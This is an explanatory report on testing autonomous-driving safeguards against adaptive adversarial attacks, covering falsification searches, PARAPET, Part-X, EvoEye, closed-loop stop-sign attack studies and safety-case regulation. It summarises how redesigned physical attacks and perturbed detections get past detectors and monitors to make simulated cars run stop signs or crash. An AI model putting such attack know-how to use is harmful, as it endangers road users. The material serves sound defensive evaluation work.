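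When an attack has no limit on its strength, the useful measure is how strong the disturbance has to be for the attack to succeed, as in the tests of VOGUES. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence for speech recognition that checks whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the beginning of the full transcript. All their attacks succeeded, and the typical change to the sound had to be only 12 per cent larger than without the defence. Both changes were tiny.

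Releasing the code and trained networks makes it much easier for others to repeat the test. Carlini and colleagues report that one team that re-examined a set of published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. If the designers change the check in response to the results, the old bypass rate no longer applies, and the tester has to design a new attack.

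## Searching for disturbances that get past a safeguard

An attack on a single image can use thousands of attempts, because a neural network processes each one in a fraction of a second. Testing a complete driving system may take an hour of simulation per attempt, and there is usually no gradient to show which change would help. The search therefore has to extract as much information as possible from each run.

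### Falsification

In falsification, the tester chooses a safety rule, such as "the car never comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian", and searches a set of disturbances for one that makes the car break it. To test a safeguard, the tester leaves it switched on and writes the rule so that a timely alarm counts as safe behaviour.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this as finding a disturbance *x* for which

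*f*(*x*) ∉ *ψ*,

where *f*(*x*) is the sequence of events that *x* produces in the simulator and *ψ* is the set of sequences that obey the rule.

Like the loss described earlier, a margin guides the search by measuring how close each run came to failure. For the pedestrian rule, the margin could be the car's closest distance to the pedestrian minus 1 metre. A run with a margin below zero is a counterexample. If three disturbances lead to closest distances of 6, 3 and 1.2 metres, their margins are 5, 2 and 0.2 metres. All three runs pass, but the third almost fails, so disturbances similar to the third are worth trying next.

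Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Both of these tasks require the probability of each disturbance, which engineers can estimate for fog but not for an attacker's choices. Falsification doesn't require these probabilities. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

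If an attacker can change a disturbance over time, the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the number of changes. Three options at each of ten moments give 59,049 sequences. Searching through possible alterations to a road sign is much easier because the alteration stays the same throughout the car's approach, so a few numbers can describe it.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for experiments that take a lot of time or computing power. After each run, it updates a statistical model of how the margin depends on the disturbance, then uses the model to choose the next run. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the margin for every disturbance, including untested ones, and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near disturbances already tested and large elsewhere.

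A common rule for choosing the next run is to maximise the expected improvement,

*EI*(*x*) = average of max(*m*<sub>best</sub> − *m*(*x*), 0),

where *m*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest margin so far and *m*(*x*) is the margin that *x* might produce. The average covers all the values that the model considers possible, and values worse than the current best count as zero. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 0.40 and the search is considering two disturbances.

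| Candidate | Predicted margin | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar to the best run so far | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| In an untested region | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.076 |

The search picks the disturbance in the untested region, although its predicted margin is higher, because the model estimates about a 5 per cent chance that the margin will be below zero. The other candidate has practically no chance of this. If the safeguard holds in that run, the uncertainty in that region shrinks and the search moves elsewhere.

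Corso and colleagues consider the method a natural choice when runs take a lot of computation or their results vary by chance, but Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many runs. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) identifies the computation needed for predictions as the main problem. With a few hundred runs of an hour each, that computation takes negligible time compared with the simulation.

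Sudden jumps in the margin are a more serious problem when testing a safeguard. A single Gaussian process normally assumes that the margin varies equally smoothly everywhere, but an alarm that switches on at a threshold can change the outcome abruptly. Near that threshold, the model may predict a safe result where the system actually fails.

### PARAPET's three models

Molina-Markham and colleagues, at the US research organisation MITRE, applied falsification to safeguards against attackers. Their tool, PARAPET, requires the tester to write three models. The attacker model defines the possible disturbances and what the attacker knows. The protection model describes how the safeguard works. The third model defines which planner behaviour is valid and how to infer it from imperfect sensor data.

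The tester writes these models as programs that make random choices. Running a program forwards generates possible situations, such as a sign with a certain tilt and the detections it might produce. The tool can also work backwards from observed detections to the situations that probably caused them. This lets PARAPET estimate the probability that a disturbance causes unsafe behaviour. A single run is not enough to judge this, because the car might miss a sign due to glare rather than the attack, and the same attack might succeed on one approach to the sign and fail on the next.

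Molina-Markham and colleagues demonstrated PARAPET on an altered stop sign. They assume an attacker who cannot access the car's systems or data but has full knowledge of Faster R-CNN, one of the car's two camera detectors, because it is publicly available. The attacker can change the sign's printed surface but not its octagonal shape. Five numbers describe each disturbance: the strength of the surface change, the sign's height, and its rotation about three axes. Limits on these numbers exclude changes so large that people would notice them or no longer recognise the sign.

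The safeguard compares Faster R-CNN's detections with those of a second camera detector, YOLOv3, and uses GPS and a map to determine where stop signs should be. Molina-Markham and colleagues measured how closely the two detectors agree in normal driving, using 45 simulated drives in different weather and road conditions. They assumed that every level of agreement is equally likely during an attack. The safeguard raises an alert if the observations fit an attack better than normal driving.

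Suppose agreement between the two detectors, scored from 0 to 1, falls below 0.2 on 1 per cent of normal approaches to a sign and 20 per cent of attacked ones. If one approach in 100 is under attack, agreement below 0.2 raises the probability of an attack from 1 to about 17 per cent. An attack that made both detectors fail in the same way might leave their agreement high, so comparing them would give no warning. The map could still help, because it shows that a sign should be there.

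But a car with a reliable map and position estimate could stop at every mapped stop sign, whatever its cameras detect. An up-to-date map is therefore a stronger protection than the demonstration suggests, although it gives no such protection for temporary signs or pedestrians.

PARAPET's score follows the ranking described earlier, with a missed sign and no alert highest, then a late alert, then a needless one. The score is also higher for disturbances that people are less likely to notice. Grading the outcomes helps the search because a disturbance that delays an alert may need only a small change to prevent it.

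### When a fixed test set cannot tell safeguards apart

Molina-Markham and colleagues compared their safeguard with a trivial one that never alerts. Their scores differed clearly on some disturbances, because the real safeguard raised an alert, but were similar on others. A tester who happened to choose only disturbances of the second kind would conclude that the real safeguard was useless.

On most of a test set, a real safeguard can easily give the same results as one that never alerts. Suppose the set contains 100 altered signs, and the car still recognises 70 of them in time. Neither safeguard alerts for those 70, which is correct. If the real safeguard also fails to alert for another ten, the two differ on only the remaining 20.

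A fixed test set can also rank two safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose safeguard A stops 98 of 100 disturbances and safeguard B stops 94. A's two failures might lie at the edge of a large range of disturbances that A fails to stop, which an attacker would find by tilting the sign a little further each time. B's six failures might be isolated cases that disappear when the sign moves slightly. B would then be harder to attack, despite its lower score.

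Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore argue that each safeguard needs its own search, and that the tester should measure how hard it is to find a disturbance that gets past it. The result depends partly on the search strategy, so if one safeguard faces a good search and another a poor one, the tester learns little about the safeguards by comparing the outcomes.

### Ten days without a successful attack

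PARAPET started its search with 100 simulated runs in CARLA, using one camera on the front of the car. Bayesian optimisation then chose 150 more disturbances by expected improvement, and none of them produced invalid behaviour. Each run took about an hour, so the 250 runs needed over ten days of computation. Molina-Markham and colleagues present this as an indication of how hard the safeguard is to defeat.

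Ten days is not much of an obstacle for a determined attacker. The runs that set up the model are independent, and some versions of Bayesian optimisation choose several disturbances at once, so much of the search can run in parallel. With 100 computers, an attacker could complete 24,000 runs in the same ten days.

The team also printed three of the altered signs, those with the lowest, average and highest scores in simulation. They tested these signs with a real vehicle in an urban car park, at midday under a partly cloudy sky.

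| Disturbance | Score in simulation | Score with the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Highest | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three scores ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real vehicle, and Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that disturbances that are effective in simulation are likely to be effective in practice. The matching order is weak evidence for this, because three scores would match by chance one time in six, and the lowest two differed by only 0.02 in simulation. Those two also scored 0.14 and 0.17 higher on the real vehicle than in simulation. With a pass mark of 0.75, both signs would have received the opposite verdict on the real vehicle from the one they received in simulation. Since the search had found no successful attack, the trials could not show whether one would carry over from the simulator to the road.

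### What a failed search proves

If the tester had picked the 150 disturbances independently and at random from the permitted set, the same kind of bound as for random faults would apply. With a true success rate *p*, the probability of 150 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent, so the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 2 per cent of the permitted disturbances succeed. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but its bound here is much looser, at about 11 per cent.

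In a set with five parameters, a region that takes up only 2 per cent of the whole can still span 46 per cent of each parameter's range, because 0.46⁵ is about 0.02. That would leave an attacker plenty of room for error. A region that spans a tenth of each range takes up one part in 100,000, and 150 random runs would have only a 0.15 per cent chance of hitting it. Yet an attacker who found that smaller region could tilt and place the sign quite inaccurately and still succeed.

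PARAPET chose each of its 150 disturbances using the results of earlier runs, so they were not independent random picks and the 2 per cent bound doesn't apply. If the search had spent 120 steps refining one promising tilt, those runs would have revealed little about the rest of the set. But a guided search that works well can find failures that random trials would almost certainly miss. If such a search finds none, that may be better evidence of safety, though it is hard to know how well the search works.

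*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates what share of a set of disturbances is unsafe. It divides the set into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each, which helps with sudden jumps. It then labels each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, and keeps splitting the undecided ones.

One test of Part-X used a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic ground-avoidance system. Each search varied three of the aircraft's starting angles to find combinations that led to a crash within 15 seconds. A search could run up to 5,000 simulations, and the test included 50 searches from each starting altitude.

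| Starting altitude | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 feet | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 2,338 feet | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,338.2 feet | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 2,338.4 feet | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2,338.5 feet | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

None of the 250,000 random simulations from 2,338.4 feet ended in a crash, although crashes were possible. Only four of the 50 guided searches found one, all using Part-X. A team that had run only one search would probably have concluded that the aircraft was safe. The failures were extremely marginal, with the aircraft ending up about a centimetre below ground level, and Part-X estimated that only about three in a million starting positions led to one.

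From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash. Part-X estimated that the unsafe share was between zero and about nine in a million, which leaves open whether any crash was possible. This estimate is more informative than "no failure found" because an engineer can decide whether nine in a million is tolerable or keep searching the undecided boxes. With an attacker, the share matters less than whether the attacker can find and reproduce an unsafe case.

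The estimate also requires the margin to vary smoothly within each box and the same input to always give the same result. A camera detector in changing light may not meet either condition. Pedrielli and colleagues left systems with random behaviour to future work. At PARAPET's speed, 5,000 runs would take almost seven months on one computer.

Coverage measures also indicate how thorough a search was. One of these, dispersion, is the distance from the most isolated untested disturbance to the nearest tested one. If PARAPET had used 243 runs to try every combination of the lowest, middle and highest value of each of the five parameters, some disturbances would still differ from every tested one by at least a quarter of the range in all five parameters. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses an average version of this distance, because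 dispersion is hard to calculate and can be too pessimistic.

Molina-Markham and colleagues left coverage measures to future work. PARAPET is supposed to estimate how many attempts an attacker with a similar search would need, but it has little basis for that estimate without measuring coverage. Molina-Markham and colleagues also reported no search against the safeguard that never alerts. If the same search had quickly found missed signs there, its failure against the real safeguard would be much stronger evidence that the real safeguard works.

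Planting a deliberate flaw, as recommended earlier, would let a tester measure how often the search finds a flaw that is known to exist. If it succeeds in only four searches out of 50, the same rate as Part-X in the hardest F-16 case, the tester would need 36 independent searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once. This is only a rough measure of the search, because a real weakness may be harder or easier to find than the planted one.

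A better search could also change things PARAPET kept fixed, such as the surface pattern. PARAPET took this pattern from an existing method aimed at Faster R-CNN and varied only its strength and the sign's position. An adaptive attacker would design the pattern to fool YOLOv3 as well. Even covering the five parameters completely would not rule out such an attack.

The published result also doesn't include a false alarm rate for normal driving. PARAPET scores needless alerts as only a mild success for the attacker, so an oversensitive safeguard could look very good in a search for missed signs.

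### Searching for a monitor's own errors

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) searches for scenes where a safeguard's risk estimate is wrong, then uses those scenes to retrain it. A search for crashes may keep finding dangers that the safeguard already detects. The safeguard is a small neural network that monitors messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. It uses the last five frames, a quarter of a second of data, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds.

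After each simulated scene, EvoEye compares the monitor's estimates with what happened. The scene's error is

*error* = average of |*estimated risk* − *outcome*| over all frames,

where the outcome is 1 in the three seconds before a collision and 0 otherwise. To create a new scene, EvoEye picks an earlier one at random and looks at the errors of similar scenes. If those errors are large or vary a lot, it will probably make a small change to the scene. If not, it is more likely to pick a new scene from anywhere in the permitted set. After every 20 new scenes, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, so the search moves on as the monitor improves.

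Cheng and colleagues tested this with Apollo in CARLA, using Apollo's real perception software on simulated sensor data. In one type of scene, six other vehicles cut in and braked on a motorway, and in the other, five vehicles crossed or turned at a junction without protected turns. They trained an initial monitor on six hours of random scenes, then gave each search method another six hours to collect more. The table shows the percentage of pre-collision frames in which the monitor raised an alarm, with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of safe frames. "Blind spots" are the frames that the initial monitor missed.

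| How the extra scenes were chosen | Motorway: all | Motorway: blind spots | Junction: all | Junction: blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra scenes | 49% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| At random | 43% | 14% | 70% | 39% |
| By searching for collisions | 40% | 13% | 66% | 30% |
| By searching for the monitor's errors | 56% | 31% | 75% | 48% |

Searching for collisions was no better than choosing scenes at random, and at the junction it was worse. EvoEye did better than both, mostly because it used the monitor's errors to guide the search. When Cheng and colleagues removed that guidance, the retrained monitor was hardly better overall than the initial one. But part of the gain at the junction came from the monitor becoming more sensitive. The published figures imply that it flagged about 6.2 per cent of safe frames after retraining, compared with 4.8 per cent before.

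The monitor is still far from usable as an emergency brake. At 20 frames a second, flagging 5 per cent of safe frames means one false alarm a second on average. Cheng and colleagues report that the initial monitor detected all 25 motorway collisions and 98 of 99 at the junction, typically 4.2 and 2.8 seconds ahead. But the precision they report implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 motorway scenes without a collision and 26 of the 33 at the junction, so it would be expected to detect nearly every collision simply because it raises alarms so often.

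EvoEye's training scenes are simulated and contain difficult traffic but no attacker. The method could still help in an attack test, where a disturbance has to cause a dangerous error without triggering the monitor. A tester could add sensor disturbances to the search and use the monitor's error as part of the objective.

The error would need a different formula for that purpose, because it treats missed collisions and false alarms alike. A motorway scene lasts roughly 400 frames, of which at most 60 fall in the three seconds before a collision. A monitor that estimates zero risk throughout misses the collision completely, yet its error is at most 60/400, or 0.15. A harmless scene in which the monitor constantly estimates a risk of 0.2 has an error of 0.20, so it would rank higher in the search. Averaging only over the three seconds before a collision would raise the error for the complete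 miss to 1.

Retraining also changes the check, so the tester has to search again. After six hours of EvoEye's search, the monitor still missed 69 per cent of the original blind spots on the motorway and 52 per cent at the junction. Neither figure includes any new blind spots the retraining may have created.

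## Closed-loop tests, road tests and the safety case

An attack that gets past a check matters only if it changes what the car does. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second for 40 seconds, with ten objects in every frame, so that it should make 4,000 detections. If it misses one pedestrian throughout the last second before the car must brake, it still makes 99.75 per cent of those detections, but the car may hit the pedestrian. If it misses all ten objects in every second frame, it makes only 50 per cent, but a tracker that bridges short gaps may still give the planner an almost correct list.

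A component test, which measures one module's output, would rate the first detector far above the second. A closed-loop test, in which the whole system drives and each action changes what the sensors measure next, could reverse that ranking.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

In the survey that counted adaptive tests, Shen and colleagues also present PASS, a platform for running published attacks against a driving system in simulation. They tested three attacks that hide stop signs from a camera detector. The car approached the sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light, for 45 combinations. They could not reproduce one of the attacks, Seeing Isn't Believing, so they imitated its effect by removing detections at the rates its designers had reported.

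ShapeShifter was the only attack that made the car pass the stop line. Seeing Isn't Believing and RP2 never did, in any combination. The table shows the results for ShapeShifter in sunny weather at noon.

| Speed | Frames within 10 m in which the detector missed the sign | Frames within 30 m in which it missed the sign | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91% | 67% | 100% |
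| 15 mph | 99.8% | 60% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 71% | 0% |

The attack affected the driving only at 10 mph, the speed at which it fooled the detector least often at close range. Shen and colleagues attribute its failure at other speeds mainly to the tracker, which kept a sign for 40 frames, or two seconds, after the last detection.

The car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, so it needs about 3 metres to stop from 10 mph and 26 metres from 30 mph. In two seconds it travels 9 metres at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph. To remove the sign from the object list in time, an attack must hide it continuously from about 12 metres to 3 metres away at 10 mph, and from about 53 metres to 26 metres away at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign only within 10 metres is therefore too late at 30 mph, even if it always succeeds at that range.

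### Attacks designed around the whole system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made a similar comparison using detections measured outdoors. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each of four detectors detected them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car never passed the stop line in 150 runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with five pairings of an attack and a detector, even though the attacks had hidden the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average, and one of them in 71 per cent.

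The 71 per cent overstates the attack's effect, because the detector, YOLOv2, also failed to detect an ordinary sign beyond about 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, the published detection rates imply that it missed the unaltered sign 66 per cent of the time. A component test should therefore always include the same object without the attack.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter for stopping, from the point where the detector can first recognise the sign to the car's minimum braking distance. The older attacks caused no violations in the cases this table covers.

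| Detector | Frames in which the older attack hid the sign | Frames in which the redesigned attack hid it | Runs past the stop line with the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 10% at 25 mph (with a further change to the attack), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign less often than the older attack on YOLOv2, but at 35 mph it made the car run the stop sign every time. Each percentage in the last column comes from only ten runs, so a result of 100 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 74 per cent.

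The vehicle's brakes and the tracker's memory also affected the result. At 35 mph, with trackers that dropped a sign after five or six missed frames, the older attack on YOLOv5 did cause violations, in 50 and 20 per cent of runs, when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, stopping in 36 metres. It caused none when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, stopping in 20 metres, because the car could still stop after getting close enough to detect the sign reliably. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98 per cent of runs across all the settings tested.

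The finding that older attacks do not affect driving applies only to stop signs. In the same study, an older pattern for hiding a person led to a simulated collision in 47 per cent of runs on average, and the redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. Wang and colleagues added these patterns to the footage digitally, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen with a printed shirt on a moving person.

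The 150 simulated runs may also understate how often the older stop-sign attacks cause violations. The simulator dropped each detection at random, but misses tend to cluster as a real car approaches a sign.

### A near-perfect object list that causes a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for object lists that get a good perception score but still make the planner fail. They changed the list directly instead of attacking a sensor. Their program first removed one vehicle at a time to find those whose absence led to a collision, then shortened the gap in detections as far as it could. It then restored detections at random, often with small errors in position or heading, and kept each change that raised the perception score and still ended in a crash.

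The study measured perception with the nuScenes detection score, which combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their boxes and has a maximum of 1. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision, even though the score was 0.98. Across five scenes and two planners, most of the failures had higher scores than 99 per cent of those that BEVFusion, a leading camera-lidar detector, achieved on real data. Simple lane following was harder to disrupt, and the highest score among its failures was 0.81, with 148 of 475 detections missing.

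An average score does not show when the errors occur. If ten boxes out of 400 are misplaced by 2 metres and the rest are exact, the average error is 5 centimetres. The program concentrated its errors when the two vehicles were close, and sometimes shifted successive boxes so that the tracker followed the wrong path.

Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system so that 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scene. This result rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent per scene, and the search found failures that the samples had missed.

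These results are strong evidence against using a perception score as the pass mark for a driving system. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody showed that an attacker could produce the errors through a sensor. Small random changes to the errors also soon prevented the crash, even while the perception score stayed high. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not brake or swerve, although Sadeghi and colleagues saw very little difference from fully closed-loop simulation in these scenes.

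### Conditions at each stage

Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey of 121 papers describes the conditions an error must meet to pass from one part of a driving system to the next. The last column of the table adds a measurement that would show where an attack failed.

| Stage | Condition for the error to continue | What a tester can record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | The false data outweighs the other sensors | Share of frames in which the error survives fusion |
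| Tracking | The error recurs over several frames and changes over time | Longest run of errors, and the track's false velocity |
| Prediction | The error is present in practically every frame, although the tracker can fill gaps | Error in the predicted path |
| Planning | The scene makes the error relevant to where the car intends to go | Change in planned speed or path |
| Collision or hard braking | The error takes effect close to a moving vehicle | Minimum distance, or the strength of braking |

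Stages after detection can amplify an error as well as filter it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of a phantom vehicle created by lidar spoofing. A phantom less than 5 metres ahead would trigger hard braking directly, but it is difficult to create against modern lidars and robust detectors. A phantom farther away that appears to move can have the same effect. The tracker gives it a velocity, prediction extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes for a conflict still seconds away. An attack that seems harmless in a component test because the phantom is far away may therefore succeed in a closed-loop test.

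Two experts drew each of the survey's diagrams by hand, using coarse labels such as low, medium and high, and agreed on a final version. The method can help testers choose which link to test first, but it does not give the probability that an attack succeeds.

### From recorded data to the road

No single kind of test covers both a wide range of attacks and the behaviour of a real car. A sensible sequence starts with cheap tests on many cases and takes the most informative cases to the next stage.

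| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Errors and false alarms with real sensor noise, over many hours | What happens after the car reacts, because the recording does not change |
| Inserted objects | Errors caused by a chosen object in a chosen place | Effects on driving, or of materials and light that the insertion does not reproduce |
| Simulation | Collisions, alarms and responses over thousands of runs | Whether real sensors would produce the same data |
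| Closed track | Whether the attack and the response work with real sensors, delays and brakes | Rare failures, because there are few runs |
| Public road | False alarms and needless stops in ordinary traffic | Bypass rates, because attacks would endanger other people |

Inserting an object into recordings from several sensors is hard because the recordings must still show the same scene. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, automate this with a tool called MultiTest. It finds the road surface in a lidar recording and picks a position where a car would not overlap anything else. It then simulates how the camera and lidar would measure the car there, accounting for objects that would block the car from view or be blocked by it. Its search favours positions more likely to cause errors.

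MultiTest needs no new labels, because it compares the detector's output before and after it inserts an object. If the detector found eight cars and MultiTest adds a ninth that hides none of them, the detector should find the same eight and the new one. MultiTest counts missed objects, phantom objects, and boxes that overlap the true object by half or less as errors.

Gao and colleagues tested three camera-lidar systems, one camera system and one lidar system. They found hundreds of errors, and retraining on the generated scenes raised average precision, a standard accuracy measure, by 24 per cent on average. The tool inserted ordinary objects, so as it stands it does not measure resistance to attack. A tester could insert an altered object in the same way, then repeat the test with the unaltered version in the same place for comparison.

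Before relying on simulation, a tester should compare it with some real drives. For the ShapeShifter attack, Shen and colleagues drove past a printed sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence with that in one simulated approach. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient for this kind of attack. But correlation only shows whether the two confidence curves rise and fall together. If the simulated confidence were always 0.2 too high, the correlation would be perfect, yet a sign that scored 0.25 on the road would score 0.45 in simulation and exceed the detector's threshold of 0.3. A better comparison would record the distances at which the detector loses the sign on the road and in simulation, at every speed in the test.

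The track test should include the strongest attacks from simulation, some that narrowly failed there, and the same scenes without an attack. Attacks that narrowly failed in simulation might work on the track, because a simulator can overstate or understate an attack's effect, as PARAPET's three printed signs suggested. Twenty track runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent, so track tests are better for confirming how a failure happens than for estimating a low collision rate.

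On public roads, engineers can first run a check without letting it act and count its alarms. They can measure needless stops only once the check can brake the car. If a car drives 1,000 hours without a needless stop, the true rate is probably below one in about 330 hours, as long as the roads and weather are typical of later use.

### What to measure while the car drives

A closed-loop report should include at least four outcomes:

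- Collisions, with the speed at impact. A crash at 5 km/h and one at 50 km/h should not count equally.
- Rule violations, with their size. PASS records how far past the stop line the car went, which separates a car that stops 20 centimetres late from one that never stops.
- The minimum distance to other road users. Two safeguards may both prevent every collision, one with 4 metres to spare and the other with 30 centimetres.
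- Needless stops, with how hard the car braked and how long it stood still.

The last of these prevents a car that never moves from getting a perfect score. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) count immobility and failure to complete the trip as hazards alongside collisions. Their guided search of simulated traffic found 520 hazardous cases in 20,635 tests of Apollo's planner, and they traced these cases to 15 causes. After they corrected four of the causes, the related problems disappeared.

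Kim and colleagues deliberately searched for problems, so the 2.5 per cent figure is not a failure rate for normal driving. They were not testing attacks on perception, but their result shows why every attack run needs a matching run without the attack. If a planner crashes in both, the attack did not cause the crash.

The bypass rate and the collision rate should appear side by side. In the earlier example, an adaptive attack got past the detector and the check in 84 of 200 attempts, and the check caught another 36. Suppose 30 of the 84 bypasses lead to a collision, and so do 6 of the 36 caught attacks because the alarm comes too late. The bypass rate is then 42 per cent and the collision rate 18 per cent. Most bypasses in these scenes caused no collision, and the bypass rate leaves out the six collisions that happened even though the check caught the attack.

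### How results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can examine. Suppose a developer claims that altering the surface of a parked vehicle cannot make the car hit someone in city traffic at up to 50 km/h. The argument might include these parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
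|---|---|---|
| The tests cover what such an attacker can do | Analysis of the attacker's access and knowledge | A new material or method outside the tested limits |
| The check stops disturbances within those limits | Adaptive searches, including one on a deliberately weakened check | One disturbance that works repeatedly |
| The car responds in time | Simulated and track runs | Slower processing, longer braking distances or a higher speed limit |
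| The check does not add a greater danger | False alarms and needless stops in normal driving | A rise in rear-end collisions |

The developer cannot turn a bypass rate into crashes per hour without knowing how often people will attack, and nobody can measure that in advance. The safety case can instead give the probability of a crash if a particular attack takes place, with a separate argument about how hard that attack is to carry out. A new detector, tracker or braking rule can invalidate earlier results, so the safety case should include the software version tested and the changes that require new tests.

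### What the standards and UN rules require

Four existing documents divide accidental errors from attacks, and none of them prescribes a test by an attacker who knows the safeguard.

| Document | What it requires | Where an informed attacker could fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Developers must look for hazards that arise without a fault, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Outside its scope, which excludes cybersecurity threats |
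| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Developers must analyse threats, rate their impact and feasibility, and manage cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life | Penetration testing is among its suggested methods, but the developer chooses the attacks |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Developers of autonomous products must write a safety case and have it independently assessed | As evidence in the case, because the standard lists topics to address without fixing tests or pass marks |
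| UN Regulation No. 155 (in force since 2021) | Manufacturers need an approved cybersecurity management system, a risk assessment for the vehicle type and sufficient tests of their security measures | Among those tests, if the risk assessment calls for it |

A safety team may leave an altered roadside object out of its analysis because it is an attack, while a security team may leave it out because it doesn't break into a network or software. A developer can prevent this by making one team responsible for deliberate changes to the scene.

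One of the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack as less feasible if it requires confidential knowledge of the vehicle. This is reasonable for deciding which threats are most urgent. But a developer who uses the rating to skip a white-box test is relying on the check's design staying secret, which conflicts with the testing principles described earlier.

The newest rules apply to complete automated driving systems. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement,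 which includes the US, China and Canada, has no such arrangement. The 1958 version is Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, write a safety case, monitor vehicles in use, and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that test tools, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. A simulator used for attack tests would need similar evidence that it reproduces the attack's effect.

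The reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM said they would do so about a month after adoption, but in the AFP article carried by The Korea Herald, an official from the UN working party behind the rules said he expected January 2027.

These summaries include no test against an attacker who knows the safeguard. A mandatory one would also not fit the general approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore submit adaptive tests as evidence, but could also submit weaker ones unless the assessor objects.

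A follow-on working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety-case provisions and the kind of hazards that ISO 21448 covers. Guidance on the safety case could naturally ask for adaptive tests, because it could require evidence about informed attackers without prescribing a list of attacks that would soon be outdated.
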